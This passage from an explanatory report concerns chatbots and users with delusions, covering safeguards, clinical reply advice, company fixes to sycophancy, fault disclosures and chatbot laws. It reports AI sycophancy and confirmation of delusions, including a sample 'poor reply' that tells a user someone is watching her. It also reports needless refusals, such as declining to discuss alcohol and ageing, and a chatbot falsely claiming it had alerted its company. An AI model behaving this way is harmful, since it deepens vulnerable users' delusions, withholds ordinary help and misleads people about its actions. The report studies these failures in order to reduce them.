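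Denials of sentience are harder to get right. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) compares how 115 models talk about their own experience. Models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family denied having any in 82 to 95 per cent of cases, while Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. Because the answers cluster by company, the paper concludes that they probably reflect company policy. A user who thinks her chatbot was trained to deny being conscious may therefore be right. In that case, the denial is weak evidence about whether the chatbot is conscious, just as any earlier claim to be conscious was. The chatbot could tell her this, and add that nothing it says about its inner life can settle the question.

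Avoiding claims of consciousness is also not enough by itself. One person who graded conversations for Kirgis and colleagues noted that GPT-5 made no such claims and calmed the user's more delusional impulses. Another wrote that the same model tried to separate the possible from the "insane" but "still keeps entertaining the ideas".

### Memory controls and breaks

Starting a new chat removes the chatbot's earlier messages from its input. This could help, because Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's consistency with its earlier messages did the most to keep delusional content going. But if the software saves notes across chats, the chatbot may continue the same story in the new one. *DelusionEval* did not test chatbots with memory, so its scores don't measure how much difference saved notes make.

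A useful memory control would list every saved note, show when a reply draws on one and let the user delete it. A user could then see why a new chat mentioned her sister's name. But someone who loves a persona may see deletion as its death, and if the persona seems to return afterwards, as Sem's did, they may think it is immortal. The screen where people delete their notes could warn them that the same model may well produce a similar character again.

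OpenAI has added "gentle reminders" to take breaks during long sessions, and Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest nudges towards sleep as well. A break gives tired users a chance to go to bed or talk to somebody else, and many of the clinical cases involve lost sleep. But when users return, the conversation still contains the chatbot's earlier agreement with them. Offering to start a new conversation, with a short, neutral summary of any practical work, might help more, provided the summary leaves out the delusion.

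A reminder at three in the morning could also feel like surveillance, because it shows that the software tracks how long the user has been chatting. A fixed timer that the user set herself would be easier to understand than a prompt that appears when software classifies her use as excessive.

### How clinicians answer a delusion

Clinicians have long had to respond to beliefs they don't share, and Aquilina and colleagues summarise the advice for doing so as "non-collusive empathy". The clinician acknowledges the person's distress without agreeing with the belief, and turns the conversation towards coping, safety and support. Psychiatrists in acute care ask what the person believes and how it affects them. They are cautious about questioning whether the belief is true, because a blunt challenge can make the person defensive and damage the relationship.

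This advice comes from conversations between people, in which a psychiatrist can watch a patient's face, return to the subject the next week and speak to the family. A chatbot may have only one message and not know who is reading it. The advice is still a better starting point than flattery or a lecture.

Suppose a user writes that a refusal proves someone is watching her. A poor reply would be:

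> You're right to be suspicious. Refusals like that don't happen by accident, and the timing matters. Someone has noticed your questions. Be careful who you tell.

A better one would be:

> That sounds frightening. I can't see what blocked your message. Automatic filters block some subjects for everyone, so a refusal doesn't show that anyone is watching you. The company may store chats, and its privacy page should explain who can read them. Do you think a friend who asked the same thing would have got an answer? If this is keeping you awake, is there someone you trust you could talk to tonight?

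The poor reply claims knowledge that the chatbot doesn't have and cuts the user off from anyone who might disagree. The better reply takes her fear seriously without accepting her explanation. It admits that the chatbot doesn't know the cause and suggests a possible ordinary one. It doesn't promise that nobody will ever read her chats, because if she found out that this was false, she could stop believing the rest.

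The question about a friend gently tests her belief that the refusal was about her in particular. Asking it works better than having a friend actually try the same request. Chatbots' replies are partly random, so the friend might get an answer where she got a refusal, and she could take that as confirmation.

If a chatbot tells a user who believes they are being watched, "Nobody is watching you. Please seek psychiatric help," it avoids endorsing the belief. But it also claims knowledge it lacks, and the user could come to see it as part of the plot.

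OpenAI has published a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. In it, the chatbot thanks him for describing his feelings, then tells him that "no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts". It explains that stress can make ordinary things seem hostile, and suggests breathing exercises and people to contact. This contradicts him more bluntly than the clinical advice recommends, though a chatbot can more safely deny that thoughts are being inserted than that chats are being stored. The reply is also very long for someone in a panic, and it ends by inviting him to keep talking to the chatbot.

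### Instructions tested in simulated conversations

Aquilina and colleagues also tested whether extra instructions make chatbots respond better to simulated users. They compared eight ways of producing a reply, mainly on the four models that anyone can download. One used an ordinary prompt and another added fixed safety instructions. In the other six, the model first did a task such as assessing the user's distress, checking for delusional beliefs, writing advice on how to reply or summarising the conversation, and the software then added the result to the system prompt.

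Checking for delusional beliefs and then writing advice on how to reply was the only method that clearly reduced how far the chatbots confirmed delusions. Its odds ratio was 0.40, which measures how much more the method helped in delusional conversations than in matching ones about distress alone. Checking for delusions without writing advice (0.68) and the fixed safety instructions (0.60) also seemed to help, but chance could explain both results.

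Checking for distress did little in conversations with a delusion, where a safeguard was most needed. It cut the odds of a more harmful reply to 0.36 times their usual level when there was no delusion, but only to about 0.97 times (0.36 × 2.69) when there was one. Asking for a summary reduced the odds that the chatbot would suggest help to 0.61 times their usual level. It also seemed to increase agreement with the delusion, perhaps because the model restated the belief before answering.

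The successful method depends on a check for delusions that often goes wrong. Llama-3.1-8B flagged delusions in 62 per cent of the messages from distressed users who had none, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80 per cent of real delusions. In preliminary tests, the methods made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, which already did very well. The team left these two out of the main comparison, so its results apply mainly to weaker models. The conversations also diverged as the simulated users reacted to different replies, which makes it hard to attribute the results to any single instruction. None of the users had a persecutory belief, so the test doesn't show how the method would work on someone who thinks she is being watched.

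In a simpler approach, Shimgekar and colleagues gave the chatbot a running score for how delusional the user's last message sounded and told it to respond accordingly. Unlike in Aquilina's test, the models did not have to make that judgement themselves. Delusional language then grew much less over the conversation. But the same scoring program both guided the chatbot and measured the result, so the improvement may partly reflect what that program counts.

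### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to retrain ChatGPT's default model. It also widened access to crisis lines and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary on such measures, quotes OpenAI employee Jason Wolfe on a change to the Model Spec, the company's public guide to how its models should behave. The section on self-harm now covers possible signs of delusions and mania.

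OpenAI published several results for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems:

- In real use, replies that fell short of its standards became 65 per cent less common than with the August version of GPT-5.
- In an automatic test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 to 92 per cent.
- Clinicians who compared 677 replies found 39 per cent fewer bad ones than with GPT-4o.

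The second result is the most striking and probably the least informative about ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. The old model was therefore bound to score poorly, and almost any different model would have looked better. The clinicians' figure is more conservative, although they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. All three results measure the replies, and OpenAI did not report whether users became less convinced of their delusions or what they thought of the switch to a safer model.

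Anthropic reported in December 2025 that a small model scans conversations on Claude's website for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with helplines when it finds them. The company also reported that, in simulated conversations, the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Claude Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions.

Claude models did much worse when they had to take over a conversation already under way. Anthropic gave them older chats in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Anthropic had not selected the chats for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. It says it trained Haiku to push back more, which some users found excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus.

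In 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7, after training aimed at relationship advice, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for such advice. The improvement spread to other subjects. Less flattery from the first message may be safer than a sharp correction later, which can seem to the user as if the chatbot has turned against her and leave her to work out why.

### Cold replies and false alarms

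People notice when a friendly chatbot turns formal. One of Tang's interviewees said that when ChatGPT would no longer discuss something, "I felt like I was losing a friend". Another was chatting about how alcohol affected him more as he aged, and the chatbot answered that it could not give medical advice. He had no delusion, but this unnecessary refusal made him think about surveillance. He no longer felt that the chatbot was on his side, and was "not sure what they're gonna use the information for".

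*The Long Conversation Problem*, a blog post, complains about a reminder that Claude received in long chats and that users could read in its visible reasoning. The blogger says it told Claude to stop praising the user's ideas and to look for symptoms of mental illness. The post compares this to a restaurant manager ordering a waiter, over an intercom, to stop being friendly to one table. The post is one user's hostile reading of an instruction meant to protect people, but a user who already felt watched would have seen written instructions to monitor her.

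A chatbot may be able to avoid confirming delusions without dismissing the user's emotions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 both confirmed very few delusions in Aquilina's simulations, but on a scale from 0 to 2, Claude scored 0.71 for dismissing the user's emotions and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38. Human raters often disagreed about what counts as dismissive, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

False alarms could do harm on a much larger scale, because most people who write strange things to a chatbot are not ill. They may be drafting a novel, practising a religion or making a joke. One of Tang's interviewees was asking about the ritual use of a prayer when the chatbot told her, "I can't break curses for you", which she found insulting. She wanted it to ask what she meant before refusing. A clarifying question takes an ordinary user a few seconds to answer and gives a confused user a chance to explain.

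Any system that looks for delusions must read the conversation. Stanford HAI notes that privacy concerns could hinder the detection filters that Moore's team suggests. The problem is worse for a user with a persecutory belief, because the filter really does monitor what she writes. A company that uses such a filter should disclose this and explain what the filter does with the result.

### Referral to a person

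Most safeguards end by referring the user to someone else. The professionals in Tang's study generally supported this because they thought chatbots were too unpredictable in a crisis. The users' views depended on what help they could reach. One user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital, was angry when ChatGPT sent him there but later decided it had been right. Another avoided the American crisis line 988 because it had once checked her location and because a call can lead to a police visit.

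A person who believes the authorities are following her may find that prospect terrifying, and a chatbot can't honestly tell her it never happens. It could offer her a choice of people to contact, such as a friend, a family doctor or a crisis line, and say what each is likely to do. Simulations can count how often a chatbot suggests help, but only a study of real users could show how many then seek it.

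*Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people who have had psychosis could write a "digital advance statement" while well, telling the chatbot which signs of relapse to look for and what to do about them. A user might ask the chatbot to stop discussing hidden messages, and name her sister as someone to call. If the chatbot later changed its manner, she could read her instructions and see why. The idea is untested, and it would not have helped the Danish student, who had no reason to write such a statement before his first episode.

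## What companies disclose and what the law requires

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to praise almost anything. One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI had withdrawn the version by the following Tuesday. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and many could have noticed its manner change twice in five days.

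### The April 2025 update of GPT-4o

OpenAI told users little about the new version at its release. The entry for 25 April in its *Model Release Notes* mentions better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". If the chatbot spent that Saturday telling a user she was a genius, neither statement would have helped her connect the praise with the update.

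OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) recalls calling this explanation "relatively thin" and welcomes the longer one OpenAI published on 2 May.

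OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update added a training signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this signal, which can favour agreement, combined with other changes to weaken the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automatic tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the new version, but some expert testers thought that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It promised to announce even subtle changes in future and to list their known limitations.

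In November 2025 Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported details that OpenAI had left out, drawn from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four said that trial users were more likely to return to the new version daily, whereas OpenAI had mentioned only "positive signals" from these users. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. OpenAI had written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, but both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

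OpenAI said the version it restored gave "more balanced" responses. Its most important omission was that this version, from late March, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman acknowledged on X had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks had their long conversations with ChatGPT in May, after the rollback. Brooks's lawyers partly blame the April update, but OpenAI had already withdrawn it when he asked ChatGPT about pi.

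OpenAI's account could weaken a user's belief that ChatGPT had judged their theory on its merits, because the praise increased for everyone on the same weekend. But a user who read that OpenAI had fixed the flattery might have been falsely reassured and trusted the restored version's praise more than before.

Micky Small waited for her soulmate on Sunday 27 April, two days after the new version reached everyone and hours before OpenAI edited the prompt. Nobody has established whether either change had anything to do with Solara's voice disappearing, but knowing the dates gives someone in Small's position an ordinary explanation to consider.

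### Anthropic's fault reports

Anthropic gave much more checkable detail when Claude's answers got worse in August 2025. The first notice in its *Model output quality* (2025), on 9 September, named the affected models and gave dates for two bugs. A full technical report followed on 17 September. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one bug sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. Another corrupted the model's output. A third came from a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

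These bugs could easily have looked like coded messages or deliberate targeting. Anthropic's technical report mentions Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions, which someone looking for such messages might well have noticed. It also says that after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. One person could therefore get bad answers repeatedly while another got none.

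Anthropic gave the dates of the bugs and added a broad denial: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." A user could compare those dates with her own chats, but she had no way to check the denial.

The company made a similar statement in April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes:

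- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten long waits. It restored the old default on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive".
- On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between steps to 25 words. It removed the line four days later, after one test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance.

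The same report says, "We never intentionally degrade our models." But with the first change, Anthropic deliberately accepted slightly worse answers in exchange for speed. It could argue that the change affected a setting and not the model, that it had explained the change on screen, and that users could reverse it. A suspicious reader will still see little difference between changing that setting and degrading the model.

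Many customers were not reassured. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. One wrote, "I don't trust that all issues have been resolved." Others still suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power, and the company acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that silence amplifies speculation and that developers need information during a fault. These customers were annoyed and, as far as anyone knows, not delusional, but their reactions suggest that a detailed report does less good after weeks of denial.

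A company may be slow to explain its chatbot's behaviour for innocent reasons. In both episodes, Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. The company also said, in a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025), that its privacy controls limit when engineers can look at users' chats, especially chats that nobody has submitted as feedback. This is some evidence that staff don't freely read everything, and it is more believable than an ordinary privacy promise because Anthropic described these controls as an obstacle to its own work.

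### What each kind of disclosure could correct

No published study has measured whether any of the disclosures in this table changes a delusional belief. The nearest evidence is volunteers' ratings of refusals and a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, in which warning users made delusional spirals rarer but did not eliminate them.

| Disclosure | Belief it could undercut | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
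| Notice of a model change | "Someone replaced or silenced my companion" | Few users read release notes |
| Fault report | "The strange reply was a message for me" | It usually comes weeks later |
| Published behaviour rules | "It refused because I am close to the truth" | Models do not always follow them |
| Published system prompt | "It has secret orders about me" | Users cannot confirm that it is the one in use |
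| Reply to a user who reports harm | "They are silent because they know" | A generic reply may seem evasive |
| Data on harm | "It chose only me" | Companies decide what to count |

OpenAI's notices of model changes have become more useful to people attached to a persona. According to the release notes for GPT-5.1's retirement in March 2026, existing conversations would continue automatically on newer models. A user who knew this would expect her companion to sound different in the same chat. The notes also record that OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational" on 22 January 2026 and "more measured and grounded in tone" on 10 February. Someone who confided in the chatbot in late January could easily have thought that it cooled because of what she had said.

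Companies disclose some changes late. On 4 February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a January update had accidentally shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking on its "Extended" setting. Other notices are vague because the company cannot describe the change more precisely. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how a new version's responses differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem.

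Published rules can show a user that a restriction applies to everyone. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, along with clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. In October it reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. A user cannot learn from these rules why she got a particular reply. The rules also cover when a model should keep its instructions confidential, which confirms that some instructions are hidden.

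Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's after an unauthorised edit in May 2025. A user who suspects secret instructions about her can read the prompt and see that it does not mention her. However, filters and routers work outside the prompt, so even a complete and accurate copy may not explain why a message vanished.

A good reply to someone who reports harm would say whether a person had read the report and what that person had checked. It would also correct any false claim by the chatbot that it had already alerted the company.

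The best evidence against a user's belief that they have been chosen would probably be a count of how many other people received the same message. OpenAI has estimated how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the estimate does not cover what ChatGPT told them. The company may have no such figures for the spring of 2025, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Outside researchers could produce the count if companies gave them anonymised data. Stanford HAI reports that Moore and his team want lawmakers to make companies disclose more about how they tune models for safety, which would help explain changes in tone.

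### Legal duties in December 2026

Chatbot laws mostly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Alexander Taylor, Small and James already knew they were talking to one, and a label saying "This is an AI" does not contradict the belief that an AI is conscious, captive or dead.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Does it cover refusals or model changes? |
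|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force | Notice of being a machine, suicide protocol, break reminders for minors | No |
| New York, first companion law | In force | Notice of being a machine, suicide protocol | No |
| New York, law of October 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Ban on flattery, claims of emotion and encouragement of secrecy with under-18s | Not directly |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force | Notice of being a machine, unless this is obvious | No |
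| China, rules on humanlike AI | In force | Notice of being a machine, reminders, help in a crisis | The draft covered withdrawals and outages |
| Letter from 42 US attorneys general | Not a law | Requests for audits and notices to users | It asked for notices about harmful replies |

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must also have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation,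 whichever is greater.

From July 2027, the act requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state will publish data from the reports. These counts will cover only suicide and self-harm. The act does not mention delusions, refusals or model changes.

The crisis referral can seem strange to a user whose companion suddenly lists helplines. SB 243 does not require the operator to explain what triggered the referral, but the notice could state that California law requires one whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts. This would be a good explanation because the user can look up the law and see that it covers other users too.

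*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws in twelve states. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii already apply, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Several extend the protocol to other dangers, such as severe emotional crises or violence, so it could cover some psychotic episodes. The comparison lists no duty to explain a refusal or announce a change of model. More laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states in 2026.

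Newer laws require more than labels, but mainly protect children. A California law signed in September limits minors' time with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's October law prohibits chatbots from flattering under-18s, encouraging secrecy or claiming to have emotions (ABC News, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). ChatGPT did at least two of these things to the Danish student, but he was in his twenties, and most of the people in the reported cases are adults.

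Rules for minors could also change chatbots' behaviour in ways that puzzle adults. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado and Georgia will require some operators to estimate users' ages. If the software mistakes a 30-year-old woman for a teenager, her affectionate companion chatbot may become formal overnight and deny having feelings. Unless the company tells her why, she may conclude that somebody has replaced it.

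Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2026. It requires providers to make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, as it usually would be with ChatGPT. The article also requires notice when a system recognises emotions. The act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a program that reads typed messages, such as the one OpenAI uses to route distressed users, probably falls outside the definition.

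China's rules come closest to covering the loss of a persona. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on humanlike AI services in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft required providers to give advance notice or make a public statement when they withdraw a service or when a technical fault makes it unavailable. That requirement would cover a retirement like GPT-4o's, but probably not a refusal or a colder tone, because the service would still be running.

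The request most relevant to delusions is a letter with no legal force, which 42 US attorneys general sent to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies in December 2025. It asked for independent audits, published timetables for dealing with "sycophantic and delusional outputs", and direct notices to users who had received harmful ones, similar to the notices companies send after a data breach. If OpenAI had sent such notices after its faulty update in April 2025, a user might have learnt that the update had produced the praise she received on particular days. But wording such as "you received delusional outputs" could sound like a diagnosis or a threat.

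Attorneys general can also sue. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. A court could decide that hiding certain facts about a chatbot misleads adults, even where no chatbot law requires disclosure.

### Company statements and outside evidence

A specific statement can do more than a bare denial to change a suspicious user's belief, because she can check it against what she saw.

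Suppose she has saved four odd replies from the past 120 days, and the company then reports a fault that lasted 30 of those days. If the fault caused all four replies, they all fall within those 30 days. If something else caused them, and each was equally likely to come on any of the 120 days, the chance that all four fall within those 30 days is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. A match would therefore favour the company's explanation by 256 to 1, compared with about 1.04 to 1 for the bare denial in the solvent example.

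That figure is too high if the odd replies came in a cluster. If someone had interfered with her chats for a few days, the four replies would have come close together, and the chance of all four falling within the company's 30 days would be about 1 in 4. The ratio would then be only 4 to 1, which is still much better than a denial. The calculation also assumes the company did not pick the dates to fit her complaint. If any reply falls outside the period, the fault cannot explain it, and the company should admit it doesn't know the cause.

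Some alarming claims about AI companies are true, and a user may know it. A user who says that software scans her chats, or that the company wants her to keep coming back, is partly right. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI now searches conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm. They also report that Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025, telling employees that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

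A relative could agree that the scanning happens and ask the user why she thinks it is aimed at her. Notices should likewise confirm what the company does to everyone before denying that it singled anyone out.

Independent sources can help because they have less reason to protect the company. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Their comparison is more convincing than a company's announcement, partly because its findings were mixed. Nina Vasan, whose laboratory worked on it, praised GPT-5's advice but said the model could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. California's September laws will add independent audits, but only of compliance with the rules on children.

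These sources also have limits. Some of the employees who spoke to The New York Times were anonymous, so readers cannot judge their motives. Auditors may depend on companies for access or money. A person with a persecutory belief may decide that the university or the newspaper is part of the plot. A friend who understands software might be more persuasive than any institution.

Outside evidence is most useful when someone records it before the company explains what happened. If researchers had sent Claude the same questions every day, they would have had dated examples of Thai characters in English replies from late August 2025, weeks before Anthropic's report. A user could then have seen that the company had not invented the fault afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues did something similar when they repeated their test of GPT-5, but their two tests were two months apart, so they cannot show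 on which day the model changed.
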